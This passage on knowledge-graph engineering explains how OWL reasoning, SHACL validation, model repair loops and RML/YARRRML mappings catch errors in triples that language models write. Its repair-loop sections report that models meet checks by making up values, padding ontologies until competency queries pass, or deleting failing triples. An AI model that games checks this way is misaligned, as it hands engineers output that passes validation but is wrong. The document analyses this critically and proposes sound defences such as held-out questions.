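The ontology and the graph are consistent if they have at least one possible world. A class is unsatisfiable if it is empty in every possible world. For example, if someone adds `ex:Interchange` as a subclass of both `ex:Stop` and `ex:Station`, which are disjoint, no interchange can exist. The ontology remains consistent on its own, but it is inconsistent with any file that contains an interchange. The Pizza Ontology, which many courses use to teach OWL, includes an unsatisfiable class on purpose. In it, every ice cream has a topping, anything with a topping is a pizza (because pizza is the domain of "has topping"), and nothing is both a pizza and an ice cream. Checking for unsatisfiable classes is useful when a language model writes the ontology, because the reasoner can find the mistake before there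 are any data.

No possible world satisfies an inconsistent graph, so the graph entails every statement. In practice, reasoners report the inconsistency and stop, so a single instance of fault 6 can block all inference over a graph of a million triples. An engineer then needs an explanation tool to find the few triples and axioms responsible. A SHACL validator instead lists each violation and continues checking the graph.

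### Unstated facts and shared names

Under the open-world assumption, a graph has many possible worlds because it leaves many things unstated. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) attributes the contrast with SHACL to the languages' different purposes. OWL was designed to infer missing facts from incomplete data, while SHACL was designed to check data that is treated as complete.

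OWL also has no unique-name assumption, so two IRIs may refer to the same thing unless something in the data or the ontology rules it out. This suits data from many publishers. For example, Wikidata's Q64 and DBpedia's IRI for Berlin both name the same city, and a program that treated every IRI as a separate thing would count two cities. This doesn't apply to plain values, since two different strings are never equal.

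### The faults in a reasoner

To give the reasoner a fair test, the ontology needs the two rules about names and parents, which an engineer can write in OWL as follows:

```
ex:parentStation a owl:FunctionalProperty .
ex:Stop rdfs:subClassOf
    [ a owl:Restriction ;
      owl:onProperty ex:name ;
      owl:cardinality "1"^^xsd:nonNegativeInteger ] .
```

The first statement allows at most one parent station, and the second gives every stop exactly one name. The table compares the results with those of the stop shape. The last three rows are errors that were not among the original seven.

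| Error | SHACL, without inference | OWL reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing quotation mark | No graph to check | No graph to check |
| 2. `ex:hasParentStation` | Passes | Passes |
| 3. `ex:TransitStop` | Passes, s1 skipped | Passes, and derives that s1 is also a stop |
| 4. No name | Violation | Passes, and derives that s1 has some name |
| 5. Two parents | Violation | Passes, and derives that st8 and st9 are the same station |
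| 6. Parent is a stop | Violation | Contradiction |
| 7. Wrong station | Passes | Passes |
| s1 typed as a station | Passes, s1 skipped | Contradiction |
| Two different names | Violation | Contradiction |
| Undefined parent st10 | Violation | Passes, and derives that st10 is a station |

Reasoning doesn't catch fault 2 because an unknown property has no axioms that its use could contradict. But OWL 2 DL, the standard form of the language for reasoners, requires a declaration for every class and property, so a separate syntax check can flag the term.

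In fault 4, the ontology requires s1 to have a name and the file doesn't give one. This isn't a contradiction, because s1 may have a name that the file doesn't mention. To get a contradiction, someone would have to add a statement that s1 has no names beyond those in the file. A script could add that statement for every stop, but it would first have to count the names, which `sh:minCount` already does.

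Fault 5 is worse, because the reasoner draws a false conclusion from it. The file gives s1 two parent stations, st8 and st9, but s1 can have at most one, so the reasoner infers that st8 and st9 are the same station. It then adds st8 as a parent of s2, which the model had correctly placed under st9. If another stop links st9 and st10, all three stations merge. Two different names for one stop do cause a contradiction, because names are strings and different strings can't be equal. An engineer can get the same result for stations by declaring them all different with `owl:AllDifferent`, and a script can generate the list from the id column.

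Fault 6 is the one fault of the seven that the reasoner catches. The steps are:

1. The file states that s2 is a stop.
2. The file states that s2 is the parent station of s1.
3. By the range axiom, a parent station is a station, so s2 is a station.
4. By the disjointness axiom, nothing is both a stop and a station.
5. No possible world satisfies all of this, so the graph and the ontology are inconsistent.

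If the ontology lacks the disjointness axiom, the derivation ends at step 3. The graph is consistent, s2 is both a stop and a station, and a query for all stations returns it. The axiom is easy to forget because correct files work just as well without it. Engineers can avoid the problem by declaring sibling classes disjoint by default, much as the Pizza Ontology does.

### Inference before or after validation

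A pipeline can run both a reasoner and a validator, and the order changes the result. By default, SHACL doesn't require any particular kind of inference (Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2021, *A Review of SHACL*). W3C's 2017 standard lets a validator work on a graph that already includes derived triples, or derive them during validation. A shapes graph can request a kind of inference through the property `sh:entailment`, and a validator that doesn't support that kind must report a failure. W3C's 2026 draft of SHACL 1.2 keeps these rules, so users still choose which inference to apply, if any.

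The table shows what the stop shape reports if the pipeline first runs inference with RDF Schema (RDFS), a simpler vocabulary than OWL that covers subclasses, domains and ranges.

| Error | Without inference | After RDFS inference |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Parent is a stop | Violation | Passes |
| Undefined parent st10 | Violation | Passes |
| s1 has type `ex:TransitStop` and no name | Passes | Violation |

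In fault 6, the range axiom gives s2 the type `ex:Station`, which is the type `sh:class` checks for. RDFS has no disjointness axioms, so it can't detect the contradiction either, and the error passes both programs. A full OWL reasoner would have detected the contradiction, but only if the ontology contained the disjointness axiom.

Inference helps in the last row, where the domain axiom gives s1 the type `ex:Stop`. The validator now checks s1 instead of skipping it, and reports the missing name. The invented class remains in the graph, so the pipeline still needs a term check.

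A simple remedy is to validate twice, once on the file as the model wrote it and once on the graph enlarged by inference. The shape can also forbid a parent from being a stop, with `sh:not [ sh:class ex:Stop ]`. This catches fault 6 whether validation runs before or after inference, because s2 keeps the type `ex:Stop`.

Sometimes validation gives the right answer only on the enlarged graph. In an example from Oudshoorn and colleagues, Linda has a pet bird in the data, the ontology contains the rule that every pet bird is a pet, and the shape requires pet owners to have a pet. Linda fails validation unless inference first adds that she has a pet.

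Inference can also make a valid graph invalid. *SHACL Constraints with Inference Rules* (Pareti, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2019) describes a mine where sensors detect radio tags that workers carry. One shape requires every personnel tag to have a recorded carrier, because rescuers need to know who is where. A separate rule infers that any tag a sensor reads is a personnel tag. If a sensor reads a tag with no recorded carrier, the graph is valid before the rule runs and invalid afterwards. The paper's method works out in advance which constraints a set of rules could break on some valid graph, so an expert can change the rule or the constraint.

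Combining full OWL semantics with SHACL is harder because SHACL can express negation. Suppose Linda's pet is a bird and a shape requires her to have a pet that isn't a dog. If the shape had to hold in every possible world, Linda would fail, since nothing states that a bird can't be a dog. Oudshoorn and colleagues instead check the shape in a single possible world that satisfies the axioms with as few additions as possible. A method that added more than necessary might create an unnamed pet for Linda because the ontology requires pet owners to have one, even though she already has the bird. The unnamed pet would have no type, so Linda would seem to have a pet that isn't a bird.

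Even with this method, validation with inference can hide omissions. If the ontology stated that every stop has a parent station, the procedure would add an unnamed station to any stop without one, and every stop would then meet a requirement for at least one parent. To find out whether the model left a parent out, an engineer has to check the original file.

### The cost of reasoning

Reasoning over more expressive ontologies can take far longer, so W3C defined three restricted versions of OWL 2, called profiles. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of a consistency check, first when both the ontology and the data can grow, then when only the data can.

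| Version | Ontology and data grow | Only data grow | Allows "at most one parent station" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | N2EXPTIME-complete | NP-hard | Yes |
| OWL 2 EL | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete | No |
| OWL 2 QL | NLOGSPACE-complete | In AC⁰ | No |
| OWL 2 RL | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete | Yes |

Problems in PTIME can be solved in time that grows at most as a power of the input size. For problems at the level of OWL 2 DL, the known methods can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. Problems in AC⁰ are easier than PTIME problems in general, and in practice an ordinary database query can solve them.

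EL suits very large vocabularies, such as those in medicine, with hundreds of thousands of classes. QL suits data that stay in an existing database, because a program can rewrite each query to account for the ontology without changing the data. RL suits large graphs in which a rule engine derives and stores new triples. All three support domain, range and disjointness axioms, so each can catch fault 6.

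These are worst cases, and reasoners handle many OWL 2 DL ontologies quickly. But the NP-hard entry means that reasoning time may become unmanageable as the graph grows, even if the ontology is fixed. A project with a large graph can keep to one of the profiles or reason over each of the model's outputs separately. Separate checks take little compute but miss conflicts between outputs, for example if one file describes st9 as a station and another as a stop.

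A graph can also grow a lot, even in RL. If repeated cases of fault 5 merge 300 stations into one, a program that writes out every equality between their names adds 300 × 300 = 90,000 triples. Some engines avoid this by storing one representative name for each group of equal names.

Adding an ontology can make SHACL validation harder. Oudshoorn and colleagues prove that, for a large fragment of OWL called Horn-ALCHIQ, validation is EXPTIME-complete when the data, ontology and shapes can all grow, even for very simple ontologies and shapes. If only the data grow, validation is PTIME-complete, which is no harder than validating the same shapes without an ontology.

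W3C is also drafting a rule language, *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026), that is separate from OWL's axioms. Its rules, written in the style of the database language Datalog, derive new triples from a graph. It could suit projects that need a few explicit rules and no ontology.

### A model that fills in facts

So far, the reasoner has checked finished output. Another design gives it the final decision. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, had experts' rules in an ontology, a language model to read the text, and a reasoner to apply the rules. The pipeline has three steps:

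1. The model finds the relevant things in the text, such as a statement and a legal issue, and assigns them to classes.
2. The model decides which properties hold, answering true or false with a justification for each.
3. The reasoner Pellet applies a rule in SWRL, an extension of OWL for if-then rules, and derives the classification.

One of the three tasks was to decide whether evidence is hearsay under the US Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule has five conditions, which together require an out-of-court statement that someone introduces to prove that what it says is true. Testimony that Susan said Tom was in town is hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that Tom was in town. Testimony that Arthur told Bill in English that Mary robbed the bank is not hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that Arthur knew English.

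The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract applies a given method to a given problem, and whether a claim about who can join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Each task had 94 test items, and the evaluation covered eleven models, including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The table shows the average F1 in percent for three set-ups. In the first, the model answered directly after seeing four or five examples. In the other two, the model extracted the facts, and then either the model or the reasoner decided.

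| Task | Direct answer | Model extracts and decides | Model extracts, reasoner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Method application | 81.7 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Clinical trial eligibility | 70.8 | 54.5 | 74.4 |
| All | 75.2 | 70.1 | 79.8 |

The overall gain of 4.6 points over direct answers is statistically significant, but method application is the only individual task with a significant gain. Nine of the eleven models improved on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 10.8 points, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 6.1.

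The reasoner has little to derive in the clinical trial task, because the key fact the model has to extract, whether the claim follows from the criteria, is nearly the whole answer. A single line of ordinary code could have applied the reasoner's rule. The score is almost 20 points lower without the reasoner, which makes these results look like the best evidence for it, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra call in the set-up without it. In that call, the model reconsidered an answer it had already given and often made it worse.

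This weakens the result as evidence for OWL, but not as evidence for letting a program make the final decision. A reviewer of Sadowski and Chudziak's submission to the *Semantic Web* journal similarly noted that every rule in the experiments was a simple list of conditions joined by "and". The revised version, still under review, adds a demonstration with class hierarchies, chains of properties and consistency checks.

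The pipeline also departs from OWL's open-world assumption. If the reasoner can't derive that a statement is hearsay, the pipeline answers "no", although in OWL this only means that the facts don't settle the question. Sadowski and Chudziak tried to make the missing facts explicit by asking about each condition and its opposite, such as whether the statement was made out of court and whether it was made in court, but the average F1 fell from 79.8 to 74.8.

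A small calculation shows which errors to expect from a rule with several conditions. If the model judges each of the five hearsay conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right in 77% of real hearsay cases:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The reasoner would miss the other 23%. A statement that fails one condition would wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. The design should therefore miss many true cases and raise few false alarms, but in the experiments recall rose from 69.0% with direct answers to 84.7%, and precision fell from 85.3% to 79.4%. The open-world assumption can't explain the higher recall, because a missing fact can only prevent a rule from firing. A likelier explanation is that the models too often judged that a condition held.

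The design also needs a task that rules can decide. When Sadowski and Chudziak used it to diagnose respiratory infections from symptoms, it scored an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 when the models answered directly. The models extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, and the examples conveyed statistical patterns that the rule did not.

### Derived axioms in the prompt

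A pipeline can also run the reasoner before calling the language model and put the derived statements in the prompt. For the stops, the domain and disjointness axioms together entail that no station has a parent station. If the prompt includes this as a plain sentence, the model doesn't have to combine the two axioms itself.

At a summer school in 2025, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues put the Pizza Ontology, with both its original axioms and the reasoner's conclusions, into the prompts of six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and asked 51 questions about pizzas (*Beyond Statistical Parroting*). They scored each answer by its cosine similarity to a reference answer, which measures how alike the two texts are in meaning according to another model.

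For Qwen2.5 72B, the average score rose from 45.7% without the ontology to 60.3% with it. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 46.4% to 55.2% when the ontology was in RDF/XML, but fell to 39.7% when the same content was in another notation. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored lower with the ontology than without it in every notation.

These results are weak evidence of the reasoner's value, because no prompt contained the original axioms alone. The gains could come entirely from looking up facts written into the ontology by hand. The largest gains were on questions such as which toppings a Margherita has, where lookup may be enough. On questions that combine several conditions, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 46.2% to 36.0%, although there were only six such questions. The score is also a poor measure of correctness. "Yes" and "No" are similar as texts, so a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question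 can still score fairly high.

### Valid derivations from wrong facts

Inference preserves truth, so its conclusions are reliable only if the facts are. Suppose the model misreads the evidence about Arthur and records that the lawyer wants to prove that Mary robbed the bank. All five conditions then hold, and the reasoner validly derives the wrong answer, that the statement is hearsay. The recorded facts and justifications help a reviewer find the mistake, but the reasoner does not flag it. Derived statements in a prompt have a similar limit, since a model can be given every rule about stops and stations and still copy st8 from a row that contains st9.

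Inference can also multiply such an error. If the ontology stated that a stop lies in the same fare zone as its parent station, fault 7 would give s1 the fare zone of st8 as well as the wrong parent. In the finished graph, the derived triple would look exactly like one that came from the table. A pipeline can limit the damage by storing derived triples in a separate graph. After someone corrects the parent, a program can then delete all the derived triples and run the reasoner again.

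## Does sending the errors back to the model repair the output?

Parsers, term checks, SHACL validators and reasoners can report errors but don't fix them. In a repair loop, a program sends their reports to the language model and asks for a corrected version. Such loops are good at getting output to pass the checks. There is much less evidence that they make the output more accurate, and they probably didn't in the most detailed experiment described here.

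### How the loop works

A typical loop has five steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. Programs check the draft and collect the errors.
3. Another program turns the error reports into short instructions.
4. The model writes either a patch (a set of changes) or a whole new version, and the program applies it.
5. The loop ends if a stopping rule applies. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

Take fault 4, the stop without a name. Under W3C's standard, the SHACL report for it contains the node `ex:s1`, the property `ex:name` and the constraint type `sh:MinCountConstraintComponent`. There is no `sh:value` field, because the problem is a missing value. A model could probably work from the raw report, but a written instruction can add things the report lacks:

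```
Problem: The stop ex:s1 has no ex:name. Every stop needs exactly one.
Current triples: ex:s1 a ex:Stop ; ex:parentStation ex:st9 .
Source row: id s1, kind stop, name Plaza de Castilla, parent station st9
Task: Add the missing name, copied exactly from the source row.
If the row has no name, reply NO VALUE.
Change nothing else. Return only the new triple, in Turtle.
```

The correct patch is `ex:s1 ex:name "Plaza de Castilla" .`, which the program adds to the file before it runs the validator again.

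The source row is the most important line in the error report. Without it, the model can still satisfy the validator by making up a name such as "Stop 1". The problem is worse for faults 5 and 6. In fault 5, s1 has two parents, st8 and st9, and the report doesn't show which is wrong. A model that can't see the table may delete st9, the correct one. In fault 6, the parent is the stop s2, and the model may replace it with st8. Both repairs turn a detected error into fault 7, the wrong parent station, which passes every check.

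If the program only adds the triples that the model returns, the loop can repair fault 4 but not fault 5, which requires removing a triple. An invented property such as `ex:hasParentStation` would also stay in the file next to its correction.

### A test on requirements for a cash machine

*OG-NSD* (Skaperdas, Cami and Bassiliades, 2026) tested a loop that writes ontologies. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrote the classes, properties and axioms from 30 ordinary-language requirements for a cash machine. A SHACL validator, an OWL reasoner and 21 competency questions checked the result. Competency questions are ones that a finished ontology should be able to answer, and here each was a query that returns true if the ontology contains a certain pattern.

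For each error, their program creates a record with the source of the report, the kind of error, the class or property concerned, the surrounding triples and a suggested correction. In their example, every withdrawal must have exactly one bank account. The resulting prompt tells the model to link the two through the intended property, keep the prefixes, avoid unrelated classes, and return only the triples to add or modify. In slightly condensed form, their formula for one round is

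$$O_{t+1} = \text{Repair}(O_t, V_t, C_t)$$

where $O_t$ is the ontology after round $t$, $V_t$ the reports from the validator and the reasoner, and $C_t$ the failed competency questions, which are optional. The requirements are not in the formula or in the example prompt, so the model apparently made its corrections without rereading the text.

The table compares the results with a reference ontology of 125 triples. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. For the repair runs, the number of matching triples is calculated from the published precision.

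| Set-up | Triples | Matching triples | F1 | Questions passed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only, temperature 0.1 | 156 | 67 | 0.477 | 11 |
| Draft only, temperature 0.7 | 190 | 17 | 0.108 | 2 |
| Validation without repair | 289 | 69 | 0.333 | 12 |
| Ontology terms in the prompt, no repair | 438 | 69 | 0.245 | 12 |
| Repair until no serious SHACL violations remain | 314 | 67 | 0.305 | 11 |
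| Repair for a fixed number of rounds | 266 | 67 | 0.343 | 11 |
| Repair driven by violations and questions | 871 | 22 | 0.044 | 4 |
| Repair that continues even without serious violations | 2,380 | 43 | 0.034 | 16 |

The plain draft at low temperature had the highest F1, and the best repair policy passed no more questions than it did. If an output has $n$ triples and $m$ of them match the reference, then

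$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + 125}$$

The low-temperature draft and the ontologies produced by the two milder repair policies each have 67 matching triples. Their scores differ only because the repaired ontologies contain more unmatched triples.

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 worsened the output about as much as the worst repair policies did. GPT-4o-mini wrote more triples at 0.7, but only 17 matched, and the ontology passed 2 questions instead of 11.

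The comparison between the plain draft and the repair runs isn't entirely fair. The repair runs also had the ontology's vocabulary in the prompt, and when the reasoner is on, the scoring includes the triples it derives, which can lower precision. The set-up with vocabulary in the prompt but no repair may be a better baseline, and the best repair policy beat it, with an F1 of 0.343 against 0.245. The round-by-round record of that best policy suggests that the repairs were not the reason:

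| Round | Questions passed | SHACL violations | Triples before reasoning | Triples after reasoning | Undeclared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (draft) | 11 | 0 | 219 | 266 | 37 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 624 | 266 | 88 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 1,022 | 266 | 162 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 1,378 | 266 | 304 |

The SHACL validator found no errors in any round, including the draft, while the number of classes the ontology used without declaring rose from 37 to 304. The whole reference ontology has only 12 classes. The shapes missed the problem because a shape checks only the nodes its target selects. An ordinary term check would have flagged it in the draft.

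The scores come from the graph after reasoning, which had 266 triples in every round. The F1 was therefore probably 0.343 before the first repair as well as after the last, and the three rounds produced more than 1,100 extra triples with no measurable benefit. Skaperdas and colleagues read the constant 266 as a sign that the reasoner stabilises the graph. This is doubtful because a reasoner only adds triples and can't reduce 1,378 triples to 266. Some other step, such as normalising the graph for scoring, must have left out most of the patches.

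### Why passing more checks can make an ontology worse

The policy that passed 16 questions passed more than the plain draft did, but its ontology was a worse description of a cash machine. It had 43 triples that matched the reference, against 67 for the plain draft. Its precision was 0.018, so fewer than 2 in 100 of its triples matched.

This is possible because the questions only look for a pattern, and adding triples can make such a query pass but never make it fail. Suppose a competency question for the stop ontology tests whether some property links stops to stations. The test still passes if the model adds `ex:belongsTo`, `ex:locatedAt` and `ex:servedBy`, although `ex:parentStation` already links them. A person or program that later fills in the data then has four properties to choose from, and a query that uses one of them misses data stored under the others.

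Rules such as "every stop has a name" can lead to the opposite error, because a model can satisfy them by deleting the nameless stop. Either shortcut can occur without any intent to cheat, since the model is instructed to produce a clean report and can do so in ways the engineer did not anticipate.

Giving the questions more influence over the repairs did not reliably improve results even on the questions. The policy driven by both violations and questions passed only 4, and the reasoner, Pellet, crashed with a programming error during its run. Skaperdas and colleagues attribute the crash to malformed constructs introduced by the repairs, but don't claim to have found a specific bug in Pellet. They also suggest that instructions about one error at a time encourage patches that fix the error but damage the output as a whole, and that a single list of all the problems might work better. They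 didn't test this.

They defend the loop as a way to make the process auditable. It keeps every draft, report and patch, so an engineer can see where an ontology went wrong. The record of undeclared classes is a good example, but a pipeline can run the checks and save the results without sending anything back to the model. Repair also uses more computation, with nine model calls instead of six for the best policy and roughly twice as many tokens.

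These results come from single runs with one model, so a difference such as 0.343 versus 0.305 may be due to chance. A current model might follow the instruction to avoid unrelated classes much better, but it would still get no warning about undeclared classes from shapes that don't check for them.

### Repairing until nothing fails

Fathallah, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Extended NeOn-GPT*, report a much more successful loop by the measures they used. Four models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2) each wrote an ontology for four domains, including wine and sewer networks. The loop then repaired the 16 drafts in three stages:

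- A parser reports a syntax error, usually with its line number, and the model rewrites that fragment.
- Two reasoners, HermiT and Pellet, look for contradictions. A tool called ROBOT finds the axioms responsible, and the model receives its explanation with the surrounding part of the ontology.
- A scanner called OOPS! looks for common modelling mistakes, such as a loop in the class hierarchy. The model repairs only the ones that the scanner rates as critical, because earlier tests showed that models often struggle with the rest.

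In the last two stages, the model can delete or replace triples as well as add them. Each stage ends when its check finds no more errors or after 25 rounds. All the checks then run once more, in case a repair in one stage caused an error in another.

| Problem | Ontologies affected before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors | 14 of 16, with up to 14 errors each | 0 |
| Contradictions | 7 of 16 | 0 |
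| Critical modelling mistakes | 14 of 16, with up to 5 each | 0 |

(A reasoner can't load a file that doesn't parse, so the figure for contradictions presumably comes from drafts after some syntax repair.)

These results show that models can fix the problems a checker describes to them. But the loop stopped only when these same checks were clean or it ran out of rounds, so the zeros are weak evidence of any other improvement. Fathallah and colleagues compared the finished ontologies, but not the unrepaired drafts, with expert ones, so we can't tell whether repair brought an ontology closer to the expert version. They also warn that a model may remove a faulty element instead of correcting it. Their evidence comes from a study of repairs to web pages, and they didn't count deletions in their own experiment.

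GPT-4o's wine ontology shows how many errors can remain after repair. Of its 80 properties that link one thing to another, 72 are symmetric, meaning that they hold in both directions, as "is next to" does. If "has producer" were symmetric, a wine's producer would have the wine as its own producer. The expert ontology has one symmetric property. GPT-4o also made 72 properties reflexive, meaning that everything has the relation to itself, while the expert ontology has no reflexive properties. Fathallah and colleagues suspect that the model assigned both characteristics in bulk. The scanner classes wrongly symmetric properties as critical mistakes and found some in the draft, but it reported none in the final version.

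### Accepting only what passes

In OG-NSD, patches went into the ontology whether or not they improved it. *HyDRA* (Kaiser, Leoveanu-Condrei and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design, in which nothing enters the ontology or the graph until it passes every check. The design uses contracts, an idea from software engineering, to specify what each stage requires of its input and guarantees about its output. Each stage guarantees the output that the next stage requires as input.

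HyDRA starts from a short description of a domain. A model invents groups of people with an interest in the domain, writes scope documents from their points of view, and derives competency questions from the documents. It then builds the ontology from the questions, one batch at a time. For each batch, a program tentatively adds the new classes and properties to the ontology and checks that every class mentioned exists, that the hierarchy has no loops, and that each class except the top one has exactly one parent. If any check fails, the model gets its previous output with a list of the violations and revises the whole batch.

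A rule that every class must be declared would have stopped the growth of undeclared classes in OG-NSD at the first round. Revising the whole batch is also useful, because the best correction may involve a class that broke no rule. The same loop then extracts triples from documents and checks them against the ontology.

Kaiser and colleagues had models build graphs from 143 biomedical engineering questions and their answers, one with an ontology and contracts and one without. GPT-4.1 then answered the questions from each graph alone. The table shows the percentage it got right, averaged over three runs.

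| Model that built the graph | With ontology and contracts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3 | 95.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.0 | 97.2 |
| o3 | 61.5 | 97.9 |

The unchecked graph scored much higher. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where most questions need only one fact, which a model without an ontology can copy almost word for word into a triple. HyDRA's ontology came from the description of the domain rather than the documents, so it had no suitable property for some facts. Kaiser and colleagues expect an ontology to help with questions that combine several facts, or with graphs that draw on many sources. That is plausible, but their only evidence is three questions of their own. A database query answered all three correctly from HyDRA's graph, while o4-mini failed when given the same graph as text.

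The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repair, because the graphs differed in both the ontology and the loop. The loop seems to have contributed to the loss, though. When many triples broke the rules, the models sometimes dropped all or most of them instead of correcting them. The next check found no violations, and the loop ended with a smaller graph. Kaiser and colleagues propose showing the model the errors a few at a time, or asking it for a list of changes instead of a new version. A program could also compare the graph before and after each repair and flag any triple that disappears without a replacement.

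HyDRA no longer sends one kind of error back to the model. Models sometimes swapped the subject and object, as in `ex:st9 ex:parentStation ex:s1`, and the violation made the model regenerate the entire set of triples. HyDRA now swaps them back itself if the result breaks no rule. Ordinary code could also repair other mechanical errors, such as missing prefix declarations, without introducing new errors elsewhere in the file.

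### When should the loop stop?

| System | Stops when | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OG-NSD, default policy | No serious SHACL violations remain | Set in advance |
| OG-NSD, best policy | It reaches the limit | 3 |
| NeOn-GPT | The current check finds nothing more | 25 for each check |
| HyDRA | No violations remain | None in the published algorithm |

Without a limit, a loop may never end, for example if two rules conflict or the source doesn't contain the value that a rule requires. How high the limit should be depends on how often a wrong answer passes the checks. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability $c$, wrong but able to pass with probability $w$, and fails the checks with probability $f = 1 - c - w$. If the attempts are independent, the probability of a correct output after at most $n$ attempts is

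$$c \cdot \frac{1 - f^n}{1 - f}$$

and the probability of an undetected error is the same expression with $w$ in place of $c$. With $c = 0.5$, $w = 0.1$ and $f = 0.4$, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong but passes | Still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 25 | 83% | 17% | Almost 0% |

Most of the gain comes in the first few rounds. The loop also raises the share of undetected errors from 10% to 17%, because some outputs that would have failed now pass with a wrong answer. If a pipeline sent failures to a person after three attempts, that person would handle 6% of the outputs. Many of the repeated failures probably involve an unclear source.

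A precise error message that includes the source row should raise $c$, while one that gives only the broken rule may raise $w$, as with the made-up name for s1. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that has failed twice on the same error is more likely to fail a third time than these figures imply, which is another reason for a low limit on attempts.

The loop also needs a way to reject bad patches. A program can run all the checks before and after each patch, and keep the old version if any count gets worse. OG-NSD recorded the number of undeclared classes, but none of its stopping rules used it. If the program had rejected every patch that raised this number, it would have rejected all three patches in the best run and kept the draft.

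Some checks should stay out of the feedback loop. An engineer could give the model 14 of the 21 competency questions as feedback and use the other 7 only to score the result. If the score on the 14 rises and the score on the 7 doesn't, the model is probably fitting the ontology to the 14 questions instead of improving it. For data, counting the triples is a simple extra check. The patch for fault 4 should increase the file from seven triples to eight, and any other count is a reason to look at what changed.

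## Why ask for a mapping or a table instead of the finished data?

In the pipelines described so far, the model writes every triple, so each row of the source is another chance for a mistake. When the source is a table, the model can instead write a mapping, and a deterministic program can use it to generate the triples. The program always gives the same output for the same input. The mapping below for the stop table has 27 lines, and its length doesn't depend on the number of rows.

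### Mapping languages and engines

*R2RML* (Das, Sundara and Cyganiak, 2012) defines W3C's standard mapping language for relational databases. Its basic unit is the triples map, a rule that a program called an engine applies to every row of a table. One part of the rule builds the subject's IRI, usually from the row's key, and the other parts each pair a property with a column or a fixed value. In its example, the row for employee 7369, named SMITH, produces one triple giving the class `ex:Employee` and one giving the name.

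RML extends R2RML to other formats, including CSV (tables stored as plain text), JSON and XML. The Knowledge Graph Construction Community Group's *RML-Core Specification* is not a W3C standard, but Chaves-Fraga, Debruyne and colleagues, in *Preface for the 7th Edition of the International Knowledge Graph Construction Workshop*, call RML the de facto standard for building graphs from mixed sources. Both languages write their rules as RDF, which takes up a lot of space. YARRRML is a shorter notation that a converter turns into RML or R2RML, and Van Assche, De Meester and colleagues (2025), in *YARRRML*, describe its syntax. A YARRRML mapping for the stop table looks like this:

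```
prefixes:
  ex: http://example.com/
mappings:
  stops:
    sources:
      - [stops.csv~csv]
    s: ex:$(id)
    condition:
      function: equal
      parameters:
        - [str1, $(kind)]
        - [str2, stop]
    po:
      - [a, ex:Stop]
      - [ex:name, $(name)]
      - [ex:parentStation, ex:$(parent station)~iri]
  stations:
    sources:
      - [stops.csv~csv]
    s: ex:$(id)
    condition:
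      function: equal
      parameters:
        - [str1, $(kind)]
        - [str2, station]
    po:
      - [a, ex:Station]
```

The `stops` block works as follows:

- `sources` gives the file and its format. The engine goes through a CSV file one row at a time.
- `s` builds the subject. `$(id)` stands for the value in the id column, so the first row gives `ex:s1`.
- `condition` limits the block to rows whose kind is "stop".
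- Each line under `po` pairs a property with an object. `[a, ex:Stop]` is the same for every stop, while `[ex:name, $(name)]` copies the name from the row.
- The last line puts `ex:` in front of the parent station's id. The ending `~iri` makes the result a link to a thing instead of a piece of text.

The `stations` block reads the same file and gives each station its class.

| Row | Triples from `stops` | Triples from `stations` |
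|---|---|---|
| s1 | Class, name, parent st9 | None |
| s2 | Class, name, parent st9 | None |
| st8 | None | Class |
| st9 | None | Class |

Together these are the eight triples of the correct file.

### The seven faults again

When the model writes a mapping, it no longer writes any names or station ids, so most of the faults can come only from a wrong rule or a wrong source.

| Fault | How it can still occur |
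|---|---|
| 1. Missing quotation mark | Not in the data, because the engine's serialiser (the part that writes triples as text) closes every string. A syntax error in the mapping stops the engine before it writes anything |
| 2. `ex:hasParentStation` | The mapping contains the property, so every stop has it |
| 3. `ex:TransitStop` | The mapping contains the class, so every stop has it |
| 4. No name | The mapping lacks the line for names, or a name is missing from the source |
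| 5. Two parents | Two rows have the same id but different parents, or the mapping has two lines for the property |
| 6. Parent is a stop | The source has a stop in that column, or the mapping uses the wrong column |
| 7. Wrong station | The mapping uses the wrong column, or the source is wrong |

Faults 2 and 3 become easy to find. Apart from `a`, a term check on this mapping has to look up only two classes and two properties, instead of the terms in every triple of the finished graph.

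Fault 7 changes the most. A model that writes triples can copy st9 correctly for 99 rows and then write st8 for the next, an error an engine can't make because it takes the value from the row.

### Scattered errors and wrong rules

Suppose a model writes the triples for a million stops directly and gets 1% of the parent stations wrong. The graph then has 10,000 wrong links in random places. If errors affect a share $p$ of the rows, a person who compares $n$ random rows with the source finds at least one error with probability

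$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 100 rows has about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 10,000 wrong links. But finding one doesn't help correct the other 9,999, because they have no shared cause. Someone would have to check all million rows to find the rest.

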